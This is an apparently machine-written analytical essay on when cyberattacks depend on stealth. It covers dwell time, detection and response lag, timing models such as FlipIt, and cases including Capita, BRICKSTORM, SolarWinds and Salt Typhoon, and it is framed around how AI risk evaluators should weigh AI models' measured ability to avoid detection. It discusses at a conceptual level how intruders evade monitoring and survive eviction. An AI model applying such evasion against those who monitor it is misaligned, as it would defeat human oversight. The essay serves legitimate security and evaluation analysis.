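# Which cyberattacks need stealth, and how much stealth measurements should count in judging AI risk

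## What does it mean for an attacker to go undetected, and what changes on discovery?

In computer security, stealth means keeping a defender from noticing an intrusion, or from recognising it as one. Some attackers need much more of it than others. A spy who reads a ministry's email usually loses the source once the ministry finds out, while a gang that locks a hospital's files and demands payment has to tell the hospital it was there. This difference now matters for judging AI risk, because AI models can carry out much of an intrusion themselves and testers measure, among other things, how well the models avoid notice. How much that measurement should count depends on the kind of attack being considered.

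A criminal group wants money from a freight company. At nine on Monday morning an employee opens a file that installs malicious software, giving the group its first access. On Tuesday the group steals an administrator's password, which opens most of the company's other machines. Early on Wednesday security software flags a strange login and puts an alert in a queue. An analyst reads the alert at three on Thursday afternoon, checks it against other records and realises that someone has broken into the network. The security staff shut down the stolen account and unplug the first machine, but they miss a second account that the group made on Tuesday. The group uses that account to copy the customer files on Friday. On Saturday night it encrypts the company's data and leaves a ransom note, and the trucks stop. At three on Sunday afternoon the staff find the second account and close it.

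A threat model describes who attacks, what they want, whom they target and how the attack does harm. In this case, criminals seeking money stole and locked a freight company's data. Detection is the moment the defender recognises that an intrusion is under way or has happened, which here was Thursday at three. Dwell time runs from first access to detection, and it lasted three days and six hours. Eviction, the removal of the attacker's access, came on Sunday. The response lag, the time between detection and eviction, was three days, and all the serious damage happened during it. The group needed stealth until Thursday, and after that it depended on the company responding slowly.

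### From alert to eviction

Something close to this happened to Capita, a British outsourcing company that provides pension administration and other services to hundreds of organisations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Capita £14 million in October 2025. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) includes a timeline that is exact to the minute in places.

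A malicious file reached a Capita employee's computer at 07:52 on 22 March 2023, and security software raised an alert at 08:00. The alert had the second-highest of four priority levels, was marked "Threat Alert – High" and gave the address of the affected machine. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. The ICO found that the average target at 16 comparable services was just over an hour. A little over four hours after the alert, the intruder logged in with an administrator's account. Staff took 58 hours to quarantine the first computer, and by then the intruder had moved beyond it, so the quarantine did not remove them from the network.

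Capita objected that its software had stopped the malicious process immediately. The ICO answered that the company's earlier accounts had not mentioned this, and that the process had still run long enough to fetch two more attack tools. A person still had to disconnect the machine from the network. The ICO reported in a short statement, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), that the centre that handled alerts had too few staff and had fallen well below its response targets in at least six months before the attack.

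It is hard to say when Capita detected the intrusion. The alert came after eight minutes, but an alert doesn't amount to detection until someone has read and understood it. Capita quarantined the machine on the third day, but staff reconnected it after a clean virus scan, so they had presumably not grasped how far the intruder had spread. On 28 March they took three more machines offline, and at 09:22 on 29 March they opened the company's major-incident procedure. Depending on which of these steps counts as recognition, the dwell time was about two and a half days, six days or seven. Even the last step came before the theft. The ICO puts the first copying of data out of the network at 17:26 on 29 March, eight hours later. The intruder took nearly a terabyte, with records on 6.6 million people, and in the early hours of 31 March deployed ransomware, software that locks a victim's data so that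 the attacker can demand payment.

Eviction can also fail. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly review of break-ins that Google's incident-response firm investigates, describes intruders who planted hidden access in hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. That access routinely survived both the standard clean-up and a restart. A defender in this position has discovered the intruder but may wrongly believe the intruder is gone.

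### Presence, purpose, identity and method

So far "undetected" has meant that the defender does not know anyone is there. An attacker may also want to hide what the intrusion is for, who is behind it, or how it works. In practice, a defender can learn some of these things without the others, and each discovery hurts the attacker in a different way.

The most familiar way for an attacker to go undetected is to hide their presence in a system. For example, intruders install BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that gives them a concealed way back in, on network equipment that ordinary security software cannot monitor. In the BRICKSTORM cases Mandiant investigated, intruders were inside for an average of 393 days before they were detected. Once the victim notices, it can remove the intruder, who then has to start again or use access the victim missed.

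Defenders can notice an intrusion without recognising its purpose. Some criminal groups specialise in gaining initial access through fake browser updates and malicious advertisements, then pass that access to a second group that carries out the more damaging attack. A security team that sees the first infection often mistakes it for routine nuisance software and gives it low priority. Mandiant advises treating such minor alerts as warnings of a serious attack, because the second group may follow very quickly. The definition of stealth therefore has to include keeping an intrusion from being recognised for what it is, even after a defender has seen it.

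Ransomware gangs have to reveal an attack to the victim for extortion to work, but they try to hide who their members are. The law firm Alston & Bird attributes the Capita attack to Black Basta, a gang that German authorities accuse of extorting more than 100 companies in Germany and about 600 elsewhere. The gang had operated since 2022, but German police did not publicly name its alleged leader until January 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Black Basta’s alleged ringleader identified as authorities raid homes of other members*. Ransomware experts told the outlet that investigators had known of the man's role for some time, so the secret was never complete, but it lasted long enough for the gang to extort its victims. A criminal who loses this kind of secrecy risks arrest, while a state is more likely to face sanctions or retaliation.

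Intelligence services have long had words for this difference. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) uses definitions from US military doctrine, in which a clandestine operation conceals the activity itself and a covert one conceals the sponsor. A covert operation, such as a coup, may have effects that everyone can see. A cyber operation can be both clandestine and covert.

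Victims often learn the attacker's method last, if at all. Capita could not establish how the malicious file got onto the employee's computer, though the most likely explanation is a visit to a compromised website. In about 42% of the cases in Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a security company's review of 661 incidents, investigators could tell that the attacker had used stolen login details but not how the attacker had obtained them. If the method is not discovered, the attacker can use it again after the intrusion is over, on the same victim or another.

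Discovery usually happens in stages. A company may learn within minutes that something is wrong, within days that it has an intruder, and years later, from a police press conference, who the intruder was.

### Surprise and lasting concealment

Attacks also differ in how long they must stay secret. An attacker who wants to lock a company's files needs surprise, which means the victim must not see the attack coming. What the victim learns afterwards matters little. Reading the company's correspondence for the next three years requires lasting concealment, which has to hold throughout the attack and after it.

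Criminals' working hours fit the first pattern. In Sophos' cases, attackers deployed 88% of ransomware and carried out 79% of data thefts outside the victim's business hours, when fewer people are at their desks. Thieves took the data a little over three days into the attack and less than two hours before the victim detected it. A spy who also wanted next month's email would need to stay undetected for much longer after the first theft.

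*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) treats the distinction formally. It models a state that holds a cyber resource, such as a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, and has to decide when to use it, given that using it today may prevent using it later. The resource's stealth, in the paper's narrower sense, is its ability to stay undiscovered if its owner uses it, and its persistence is its ability to stay undiscovered if its owner does not (University of Michigan, *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack*).

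A hypothetical example shows why both matter. Suppose a flaw has a 90% chance of staying secret for another year if unused, and a 20% chance if used. Using it now lowers the chance by 70 percentage points, so the owner should wait for an occasion important enough to justify that. Now suppose the software's maker is likely to find the flaw soon anyway, so its chance of staying secret for a year is only 30% even if unused. Using it lowers the chance by only 10 points, to the same 20%, so the owner has little reason to wait. In both cases, the flaw's poor stealth would rule it out for daily spying, but it could still be used for a single attack if it stayed secret until then.

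### What dwell times can and cannot tell

Dwell time is the nearest thing to a public measure of stealth in real attacks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024* (Kutscher, 2024) defines it as the time an attacker is on a system from compromise to detection. The median across Mandiant's investigations was 16 days in 2022, 10 in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The 2025 median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of all cases, up from 43% a year earlier. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14%.

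Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, thinks the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days likely reflects attackers' growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. The executive edition of Mandiant's report attributes the rise largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. The second explanation is safer, because espionage groups' share of the attackers Mandiant tracked doubled from 8% to 16%, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. More long cases raise the median even if no attacker has become better at hiding.

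All of these figures come from intrusions that somebody found and then paid somebody to investigate, so the medians leave out spies who left unnoticed or are still there. The start of an intrusion can also be uncertain. Many organisations keep their logs, the automatic records of activity on their systems, for only 90 days, so after a 393-day intrusion the records of the first entry are gone. Each median also describes one firm's clients rather than cyberattacks in general. Sophos, 84% of whose cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, reports a median dwell time of three days, compared with Mandiant's 14. Sophos's median was two days among customers whose systems it was already monitoring, and five among those who called in its incident-response team, or six excluding ransomware.

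Ransomware also distorts dwell-time figures, because the attackers often reveal themselves. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attacker told the victim 44% of the time, slightly more often than the victim's own staff found out (41%). When the attacker told the victim, dwell time ended because the gang had finished and wanted to be paid. A short dwell time in such cases may only mean that the criminals worked fast, not that the defence was good. Kutscher acknowledged in 2024 that ransomware helps to bring the median dwell time down, though he still counted that year's fall as a win for defenders.

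The 122-day figure for North Korean workers measures how long a false identity held up. The employer knows the worker is there and has provided a login and a salary. The figure belongs in the same table as the one for espionage only because both periods end when the victim realises it has been deceived.

Most importantly, dwell time measures how long an attacker stayed, which may be longer than the attacker needed. Mandiant also employs red teams, specialists who attack a client's systems with its permission to test them, and Kutscher reported that they needed five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. The median dwell time for real intruders in the same edition was ten days. A spy found on day 122 may have copied the one important file in the first week, or may have been waiting for a document that did not yet exist. To tell which, investigators need to know what the attacker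 was after and how long it takes to get it. Dwell-time statistics do not record this required time.

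## How can one tell whether an attack needs stealth?

An attack needs stealth if reaching the goal takes longer than detection and response together, if discovery would destroy what the attacker has already gained, or if discovery would take away access or a method the attacker needs for a later attack. If none of these is true, the attacker doesn't need to avoid setting off alarms.

### Is there enough time?

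Robbers who smash a jeweller's window use no stealth. Winn Schwartau, who introduced time-based security in 1999, calculates how long such robbers have. The alarm sounds after one second and they expect the police to take two minutes, so they have 121 seconds to fill their bags. Schwartau's rule is that a defence holds if P > D + R, where P is how long the protection keeps the attacker out, D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to respond. Ordinary window glass adds almost nothing to P, so the robbers escape even though the alarm is ringing.

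For an intruder in a network, D + R should be compared with the required time, which is how long the attacker must keep access to reach the goal. In the freight-company example, the criminals needed about five and a half days and the company took a little over six to detect and evict them, so the criminals finished with less than a day to spare. If staff had found the second account on Friday, the attack would not have stopped the trucks.

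Guards at nuclear sites plan around the same comparison. *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a training module from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, includes a case in which thieves need 155 seconds to get in, take nuclear material and leave, while the guards need 140 seconds to arrive. An alarm therefore helps only in the first 15 seconds. The thieves spend most of that time crossing the fence, where the sensors will very probably miss them. The sensor on the building's door will very probably catch them, but by then they need only another 100 seconds, so the guards arrive too late. The proposed remedy is to add a second door and restraints on the containers, which lengthen the theft to 240 seconds, and cameras that let the guards see what set off the alarm. The thieves then still need 160 seconds after getting through the doors, so an alarm there brings the guards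 in time, and the thieves have to get past the door sensor unnoticed, which they didn't need to do before.

Good figures for required time in real intrusions are scarce. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, examined 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database and found only five with an exact time for the theft of data. Four of those also had a measured time to discovery. In all four, the thieves got the data out before the victims discovered the intrusion: two days against 15 days, a week against 10 days, two weeks against a month, and two months against a year. Four cases are far too few to generalise from.

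### What survives discovery?

Detection tolerance is how much of an attack's value survives if the defender notices it at a given point. A spy may need only ten minutes to copy a negotiator's instructions, but if the negotiator's government finds out a week before the talks, it can change the instructions. This theft has almost no detection tolerance until the talks begin, and nearly complete tolerance once both sides have signed. Stealing embarrassing letters for blackmail has a high detection tolerance from the start, because the letters stay embarrassing even if their owner knows about the theft.

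Detection tolerance often changes in jumps. On Thursday the group inside the freight company had only passwords, and a prompt eviction would have left it with nothing of value. On Friday it got the customer files, and discovering the group after that could not undo the theft.

Discovery can even leave the attacker worse off than if it had never attacked. Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* gives the example of the alleged American bugging of German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, which harmed relations between the two countries when it came out. An attacker with that much to lose may want to stay hidden long after the operation ends.

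### Will the attacker need it again?

Losing a method of attack can set an attacker back much more than losing access to one victim. Suppose a gang knows of one unreported software flaw and plans to use it to rob 200 companies, each within an hour. No single robbery needs much stealth. But if the first victim works out how the gang got in and tells the software's maker, the maker can issue a fix to the other 199. The gang therefore has a reason to hide its method, even though it doesn't mind victims noticing the robberies.

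### A simple model

A small model puts rough sizes on these differences. It is an original illustration with round numbers, not a published result.

Suppose the defender detects the intruder at a constant rate of h per day, so that detection takes 1/h days on average, and let r be the response lag in days. The chance that the intruder stays undetected for s days is exp(−hs). An attack that needs t days fails only if the defender detects it more than r days before the end, because a later detection leaves no time to respond. It therefore succeeds with probability exp(−h(t − r)) if t is greater than r, and always succeeds otherwise.

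A spy who collects information worth v per day until evicted gets v(1/h + r) on average, where 1/h is the average number of days until detection and r is the number of days the response then takes. This assumes complete detection tolerance, meaning that the information keeps its value after the victim learns of the theft. An attacker who wants to use access on a future day T gains nothing before then, so the attack's value depends on the chance of still having access that day, which is exp(−h(T − r)).

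Suppose the response lag is one day. The median time to detection is 14 days for an ordinary intruder, with h = 0.05, and 139 days for one who is ten times harder to detect, with h = 0.005. Mandiant reported similar medians, 14 days for all its cases and 122 days for espionage.

| | h = 0.05 | h = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a three-day attack succeeds | 90% | 99% |
| Average haul from continuous collection | 21 days' worth | 201 days' worth |
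| Chance of still having access after a year | about 1 in 80 million | 16% |

Making the intruder ten times stealthier adds only a tenth to the expected harm from three-day attacks. But it multiplies the amount the spy steals almost tenfold, and it raises the chance of keeping access for a year from nearly zero to about one in six. An evaluator can't tell how much a tenfold gain in stealth increases the risk without knowing what the attacker is trying to do.

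These results depend heavily on the defender. Farhang and Grossklags found 58 usable figures for how long victims took to contain an incident, which averaged a little over ten days. The database counts containment time from the break-in, but many of the figures were shorter than the time to discovery, so Farhang and Grossklags think many victims reported how long the clean-up took instead. If r is ten days, the three-day attack always succeeds in the model, so extra stealth adds nothing.

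Against a very fast defender, even a three-day attack needs a good deal of stealth. Suppose that detection takes half a day on average (h = 2) and eviction follows within about a quarter of an hour (r = 0.01). The three-day attack now succeeds about 0.25% of the time, while an intruder ten times harder to detect would succeed 55% of the time. An intruder with no extra stealth could do about as well by finishing in three-tenths of a day, which would succeed 56% of the time. It therefore makes little sense to sort attacks permanently into those that need stealth and those that don't, because the same three-day theft needs almost no stealth at a company that checks its alerts once a week and a lot at one that watches its network around the clock.

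### Trying again

An attacker with poor stealth who isn't limited to one chance can make up for it by trying many times, provided that any victim will do. An intruder who gets caught nine times out of ten but can make 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, bases an economic argument on this difference. The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on how many people it reaches, while a targeted attack takes effort for each victim. Herley told a workshop that with scalable attacks "you attack everyone as often as possible", according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and has to look for the few whose accounts are worth much more than average.

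An attacker who needs to get into one particular ministry or power company can also try again, but the defender learns from each failure, so the attempts are not independent. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, starting from 10%, the total chance of getting in stays below about 19%, however many times the attacker tries. Such an attacker has to care about stealth from the first attempt, unlike a criminal with a list of 20 interchangeable companies.

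Making many attempts also stops helping if one discovery exposes the method everywhere. Suppose an attacker uses the same tool on one victim after another. If every failure exposes the tool and the victim warns all the others in time, the overall chance of success is 10%, the same as for a single attempt. If each failure has only a one-in-four chance of exposing the tool, an attacker with 20 potential victims succeeds at least once about 31% of the time.

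In practice, warnings spread slowly. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that about 30% of publicly known flaws still had no fix after a month. They argue that Chinese espionage could continue, although victims often discovered it, because many targets had not installed fixes even for known flaws. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, which draws on two million attack signatures, concludes that mass attackers do best by updating their tools slowly and selectively, keeping old attacks until a new one is likely to earn enough to justify the work. If exposed methods stopped working everywhere at once, these attackers would have to update their tools much faster. Exposure therefore harms a mass attacker less than it would in the worst case, but it does more harm to an attacker whose only targets are careful organisations that install fixes promptly.

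### When to use a secret and when to wait

Axelrod and Iliev model how an attacker who will need a method again decides whether to use it now or save it. The decision depends on the method's stealth (S), the chance that it lasts another year if used; its persistence (P), the chance that it lasts another year if left unused; and the stakes, or how much the attacker would gain by using it now. The attacker knows the current stakes but not future ones, and so sets a threshold and uses the method whenever the stakes reach it.

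Let p be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w the discount on gains that come a year later. The value V of owning the method is then

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV.

The first part covers years when the owner uses the method, takes the gain and may still have the method afterwards, and the second covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)], and the best threshold maximizes V.

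Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die whose roll sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6. Take w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. The method is worth 2.94 if its owner waits for a 6, 5.47 if the owner uses it every year, and 5.77 under the best policy, which is to use it on a 3 or higher. If S rises to 0.8, using the method no longer adds to the risk of losing it, so the owner should use it every year, and its value more than doubles to 12.5. Better stealth therefore helps each attack succeed and also makes attacks worthwhile at lower stakes, so there are more of them.

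Persistence has the opposite effect, because an owner whose secret will keep can wait. Axelrod and Iliev infer that when more people search for flaws, owners will use theirs sooner. The distribution of the stakes matters too. If the faces of the die were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, the owner with S = 0.4 should wait for at least an 8, because the method is worth saving for a rare crisis. A thief with stolen card numbers gains about the same on any day and so has no reason to wait.

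Axelrod and Iliev applied their model to four historical cases. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, had low persistence because it relied on several unknown flaws that somebody might find at any time. It also had high stealth, going undetected for 17 months. Together with high stakes, these favour immediate use, which is apparently what happened. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which hit 30,000 workstations, was easy to notice, but Axelrod and Iliev think that Iran's wish to show a quick response made the stakes high enough to justify it. They explain everyday Chinese espionage by low persistence or by high stealth against some targets. The fourth case is an analogy from trade. In 2010 China halted exports of rare-earth materials during a dispute with Japan, and importers responded by developing other supplies. The model favours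 waiting for a bigger crisis in this case, so Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too early.

These cases are weak evidence for the model because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the stakes after seeing what each country did, and when a country's behaviour did not fit the model, they judged that the country had made a mistake. Paulson and Griffin object that the stakes are too vague to be useful, since people in a heated political debate will call almost any situation high-stakes. A blog post from the University of Kent makes a similar complaint, that the user must guess some probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure.

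Paulson and Griffin's own version drops the threshold and subtracts the losses that follow discovery. They prove that if gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the owner should either use the weapon at once or never use it. Waiting becomes worthwhile only when future gains are uncertain, and in their simulations of that case, the best time to use the weapon depended heavily on the size of the random swings. Axelrod and Iliev's model is most useful for separating stealth from persistence, a distinction that can be made without quantifying the stakes of a war.

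### FlipIt and eviction without detection

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the defender makes no choices. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies a contest in which an attacker and a defender keep taking the same thing from each other, such as a password or a server, without seeing each other's moves. Pressing a button gives a player control and reveals whether the other player had it until then. Players have no other way to find out. Each player's score is the time spent in control minus a penalty for each press.

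A company can sometimes evict an attacker it hasn't detected. For example, resetting a stolen password shuts out anyone who stole it, even if the company didn't know about the theft.

Suppose the company resets the password every eight days and the attacker steals it at random moments. Each theft gives the attacker four days of access on average. If stealing the password costs as much as five days of access are worth, the attacker loses on average and should give up. In general, a defender can deter this kind of attacker by resetting at regular intervals shorter than twice the cost of a break-in, measured in days of access. An attacker who can find out when the last reset happened is harder to deter, because stealing the password right afterwards gives almost the full eight days. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can remove this advantage by spacing the resets at random, so that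 knowing when the last one happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next.

Random resets also limit how much stealth helps in the model above. If resets happen every 30 days on average, the ordinary spy's haul falls from 21 days' worth to about 13, and the haul of a spy who is ten times harder to detect falls from 201 to about 26. The extra stealth then only doubles the haul, because a reset usually ends the stealthier spy's access before anyone detects it. This assumes that resets remove the intruder, but some of the hidden access that Mandiant found survived a standard clean-up.

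Farhang and Grossklags combined FlipIt with Schwartau's detection and response times. If an attacker strikes every 100 days, the defender checks every 20 days, and detection and response each take five days, the defender is in control 80% of the time. Cutting a day from response helps as much as cutting a day from detection. This matches the formula for the spy's haul, which adds the response lag to the average time to detection.

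Van Dijk and colleagues intend the game for attackers who want lasting control rather than a single mission, so it is of little use for analyzing a three-day theft. Control in the game is also all or nothing, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025) keeps that rule in a version with disloyal insiders. One successor, FlipThem, covers several resources. According to *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024), the attacker needs every resource in one variant and any single one in the other. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of taking each of ten servers, the attack succeeds 65% of the time when any one server is enough and once in ten billion attempts when all ten are needed.

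### Where the constant chance breaks down

The simple model's least realistic assumption is that the chance of detection is the same every day. An intruder who spends the night copying files gives the defender more to notice than one who does nothing. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models how an insider's activity affects detection in a network with decoys. In this model, suspicion passes through several stages before detection, and the speed of the final stage depends on what the insider has visited.

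Detection in stages favours quick attackers. Suppose detection still takes 20 days on average, as with h = 0.05, but requires three stages of equal average length. Defenders rarely complete all three in the first two days, so the three-day attack succeeds 99.6% of the time instead of 90%. The chance of keeping access for a year falls below one in 80 million.

The risk of discovery may also fall once an intruder has settled in. In Farhang and Grossklags's data, the 150 incidents with exact discovery times went undiscovered for an average of 198 days. Defenders found 23% of these intruders within 20 days, compared with the roughly 10% expected if the daily chance of discovery were constant and the average were the same. The implied daily chance was about 1.3% in the first 20 days, 0.3% from day 20 to day 60, and 0.6% from day 60 to day 198. The later rise may not mean much, because many victims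 gave round figures such as six months or a year.

The early fall has two possible explanations. Breaking in and exploring may be the noisiest part of an intrusion, so an intruder who gets through it becomes safer. Or each intruder's risk may stay constant over time, with clumsy intruders caught early and careful ones left over. The data are consistent with both explanations. An attacker needs to be good at hiding mainly at the beginning if the first is right, and throughout the intrusion if the second is.

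Detections also come in bursts. *Burstiness of Intrusion Detection Process* (Harang and Kott, 2017) found strong clustering and memory in records from the networks of several large organisations, which a constant chance of detection would not produce. A model that switches between two or more processes could reproduce the pattern. For an attacker, this could mean quiet periods are safer than the average suggests and one discovery makes another more likely soon afterwards. If so, the 20 attempts in the earlier calculation would not be independent either, at least within one organisation.

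These departures hardly affect the three-day attack, which had a good chance against the ordinary defender anyway. They matter most for long stays. If the daily chance of detection is 5% for the first 20 days and 0.5% after that, the chance of still having access after a year is nearly 7%, compared with one in 80 million at a constant 5%. A test of only the first few days of an intrusion could therefore misjudge the same attacker's chance of staying for a year by a factor of millions.

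## Why does espionage depend on staying hidden, and when does it not?

Most espionage takes time, and discovery can both cut off new information and spoil what the spy already has. A spy who reads a ministry's email learns something new every day until the ministry evicts them. If the ministry knows what the spy has read, it can also change its plans and codes, move sensitive conversations out of email, or leave the spy's access alone and write messages meant to mislead.

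A spy can suffer the second loss without losing access. In 1927 British ministers quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. Britain could still intercept Soviet telegrams afterwards, but Moscow's diplomats switched to one-time pads, a form of encryption that codebreakers cannot break if users follow the rules.

A defender can harm a spy more by misleading him than by evicting him. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, traced a 75-cent accounting error to an intruder. Stoll watched the intruder for months instead of locking him out, then planted invented documents about a missile-defence project. The intruder spent so long copying them that investigators could trace the call to West Germany, where his group was selling what it found to the KGB. The delay in evicting him led to his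 arrest, whereas in the simple model above every day between detection and eviction adds to what the spy steals.

Police surveillance has the same weakness. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) describes an intrusion into a system that stores records of calls to and from people the FBI is watching. A foreign service that reads these records may learn which of its agents are under suspicion, and can withdraw them or use them to feed the FBI false information. But the FBI began investigating odd activity in the system on 17 February 2026. Once it knows the numbers were exposed, it can treat what it hears on those phones with suspicion, so the foreign service also loses part of its advantage.

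### BRICKSTORM and unwatched devices

The BRICKSTORM intrusions show how long spies can stay in systems that nobody monitors. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) describe cases that Mandiant had handled since March 2025, mostly at American law firms, technology companies and firms that provide software or outsourced services. They attribute them to a group they call UNC5221 and to related groups, all with suspected links to China.

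The intruders placed the backdoor on network appliances, the specialised machines that connect and protect a company's computers, and on the servers that manage its virtual machines. These devices lack ordinary security software and are often missing from companies' equipment lists and central logs. The intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days, about three times Mandiant's median for espionage, although a few very long cases can raise an average.

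Much of what the intruders wanted took time to collect. In many cases they read the email of key individuals, including people working on matters of economic or intelligence interest to China. A law firm's correspondence about a trade dispute, for example, arrives over months, so a spy who leaves after a week misses most of it. But the intruders also downloaded whole collections of source code, which takes far less time, so not all of the 393 days can be counted as time they needed.

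The attackers also prepared for discovery. They typically worked through one infected device and kept two or more others in reserve. At one company, they installed another copy of the backdoor after the investigation had begun and set it to stay inactive for months. A company that cleaned only the devices it knew about would have detected the attackers without removing them.

Old logs would help a victim find the rest, but a company that keeps them for only 90 days has records of less than a quarter of a 393-day intrusion. It doesn't know how the intruder got in, and it has little evidence of what the intruder copied during the first ten months. Kutscher points out that the appliances have minimal storage and so keep few traces. In several cases the intruders had already removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups. The victim may then know that someone was there but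 not which of its secrets to change.

### SolarWinds and the cost of a shared method

Mandiant found no sample or control address for the BRICKSTORM backdoor that was used against more than one victim, so a law firm that discovered the backdoor could give other firms little to search for. Russia's foreign intelligence service took a greater risk in 2020 by reaching many victims through one piece of software.

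It had broken into SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks, and hidden a backdoor in Orion's official updates. As many as 18,000 customers installed the tainted updates from March 2020 onwards. The intruders went further into only a small share of them, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. In December the security company FireEye traced the break-in to Orion while investigating a theft of its own tools. On the day the news came out, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions. Within days FireEye, Microsoft and a third company had taken over the internet address the backdoor contacted and used it to shut down copies of the backdoor.

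One victim's discovery of the intrusion therefore closed the shared route into all the others. The intruders kept access to some networks where they had already set up a separate way in, but they lost the thousands where they had not yet done anything.

In the simple model, if 100 victims each have the same independent chance of detecting the intruder, the first detection comes 100 times sooner on average than it would with one victim. For a method used against all 100 to last nine months on average, each victim would have to take about 74 years on average to detect the intruder. With 18,000 equally exposed victims, each would have to take about 13,000 years. An attacker who relies on a shared method therefore has good reason to leave most of the victims alone.

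These figures are based on the assumption that any victim who notices the intruder also finds the method, but that isn't always true. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department noticed suspicious traffic from one of its Orion servers in May 2020, but that its investigators didn't find the cause. The campaign continued for another half a year. One victim noticing an intruder didn't have to end it, as long as nobody worked out that the intruder had come in through the update.

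### Salt Typhoon and discovery without eviction

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that spied on telephone companies, kept its access long after the authorities found out. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group breached at least nine large American telecommunications and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, including then presidential candidate Donald Trump.

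The FBI dates the Salt Typhoon intrusions to at least 2019, and the government began investigating them in late spring 2024. In December 2024, officials confirmed that the group still had access to telecom networks, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Jeff Greene of CISA said it was impossible to predict when the hackers would be fully evicted, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. government says Salt Typhoon is still in telecom networks*. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the FBI's Brett Leatherman described the hackers as largely contained but was still waiting for the companies to say whether the hackers were gone.

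The most detailed official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory that agencies from 12 other countries also signed. It lists internet addresses that the attackers used between August 2021 and June 2025, so the activity continued for about a year after the American investigation began. But the advisory covers several countries, and the activity it describes only partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon, so it doesn't establish that the group was still inside any particular American company in June 2025. The December 2024 statements are firmer evidence about American companies, and they put the response lag at six months or more.

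Nobody has publicly settled whether the Salt Typhoon intrusion has ended, or when. AT&T, Verizon and Lumen said they had removed or contained the intruders, but American officials continued to say the group was active in the country's networks, CyberScoop reported. In December 2025 Senator Mark Warner complained that the intelligence agencies had given conflicting assessments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that Mandiant had assessed the security of AT&T and Verizon but neither company would give Congress the results, in a letter published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. Outsiders therefore can't check the companies' claims, which may be true.

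Part of the difficulty was that exposing any one method would not shut the group out. NSA, CISA and FBI had seen the attackers exploit only publicly known flaws, and Greene said each victim's case was different. Fixing one company's network therefore did little to protect the next. An evicted intruder could also look for another known flaw that the company had not fixed. Greene told reporters he expected evicted intruders to return, according to Fortune (2024).

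The intruders also kept several ways into each network. The advisory warns that closing only some of them may alert the intruders and make full eviction harder. It recommends mapping all of their access where possible, then removing it all at once. A careful defender may therefore leave a spy in place for weeks after detection. The intruders often break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone has noticed them, so the defenders have to keep their plans secret.

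T-Mobile fared much better and largely avoided a widespread breach. Its staff spent months looking for suspicious activity in 2024 and caught the intrusion early. Its security chief and three colleagues then went to a data centre near Seattle and cut the affected system's cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). One company's experience proves little, but it fits Leatherman's explanation in CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official* that the longer intruders have been in a network, the more ways they can create to stay there. The simple model treats the response lag as fixed. If Leatherman is right, each month of hiding also lengthens the lag, so Salt Typhoon could survive discovery partly because it had stayed hidden for years.

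Salt Typhoon's access was probably worth less after discovery. In the same interview, Leatherman said the intruders were dormant and not actively taking information, although the joint advisory warned of recurring, large-scale theft from compromised networks. The FBI and other agencies had urged Americans to use encrypted messaging apps, whose contents a spy inside a phone company can't read. Officials who followed that advice could keep their most valuable conversations from Salt Typhoon even while it was still in the network.

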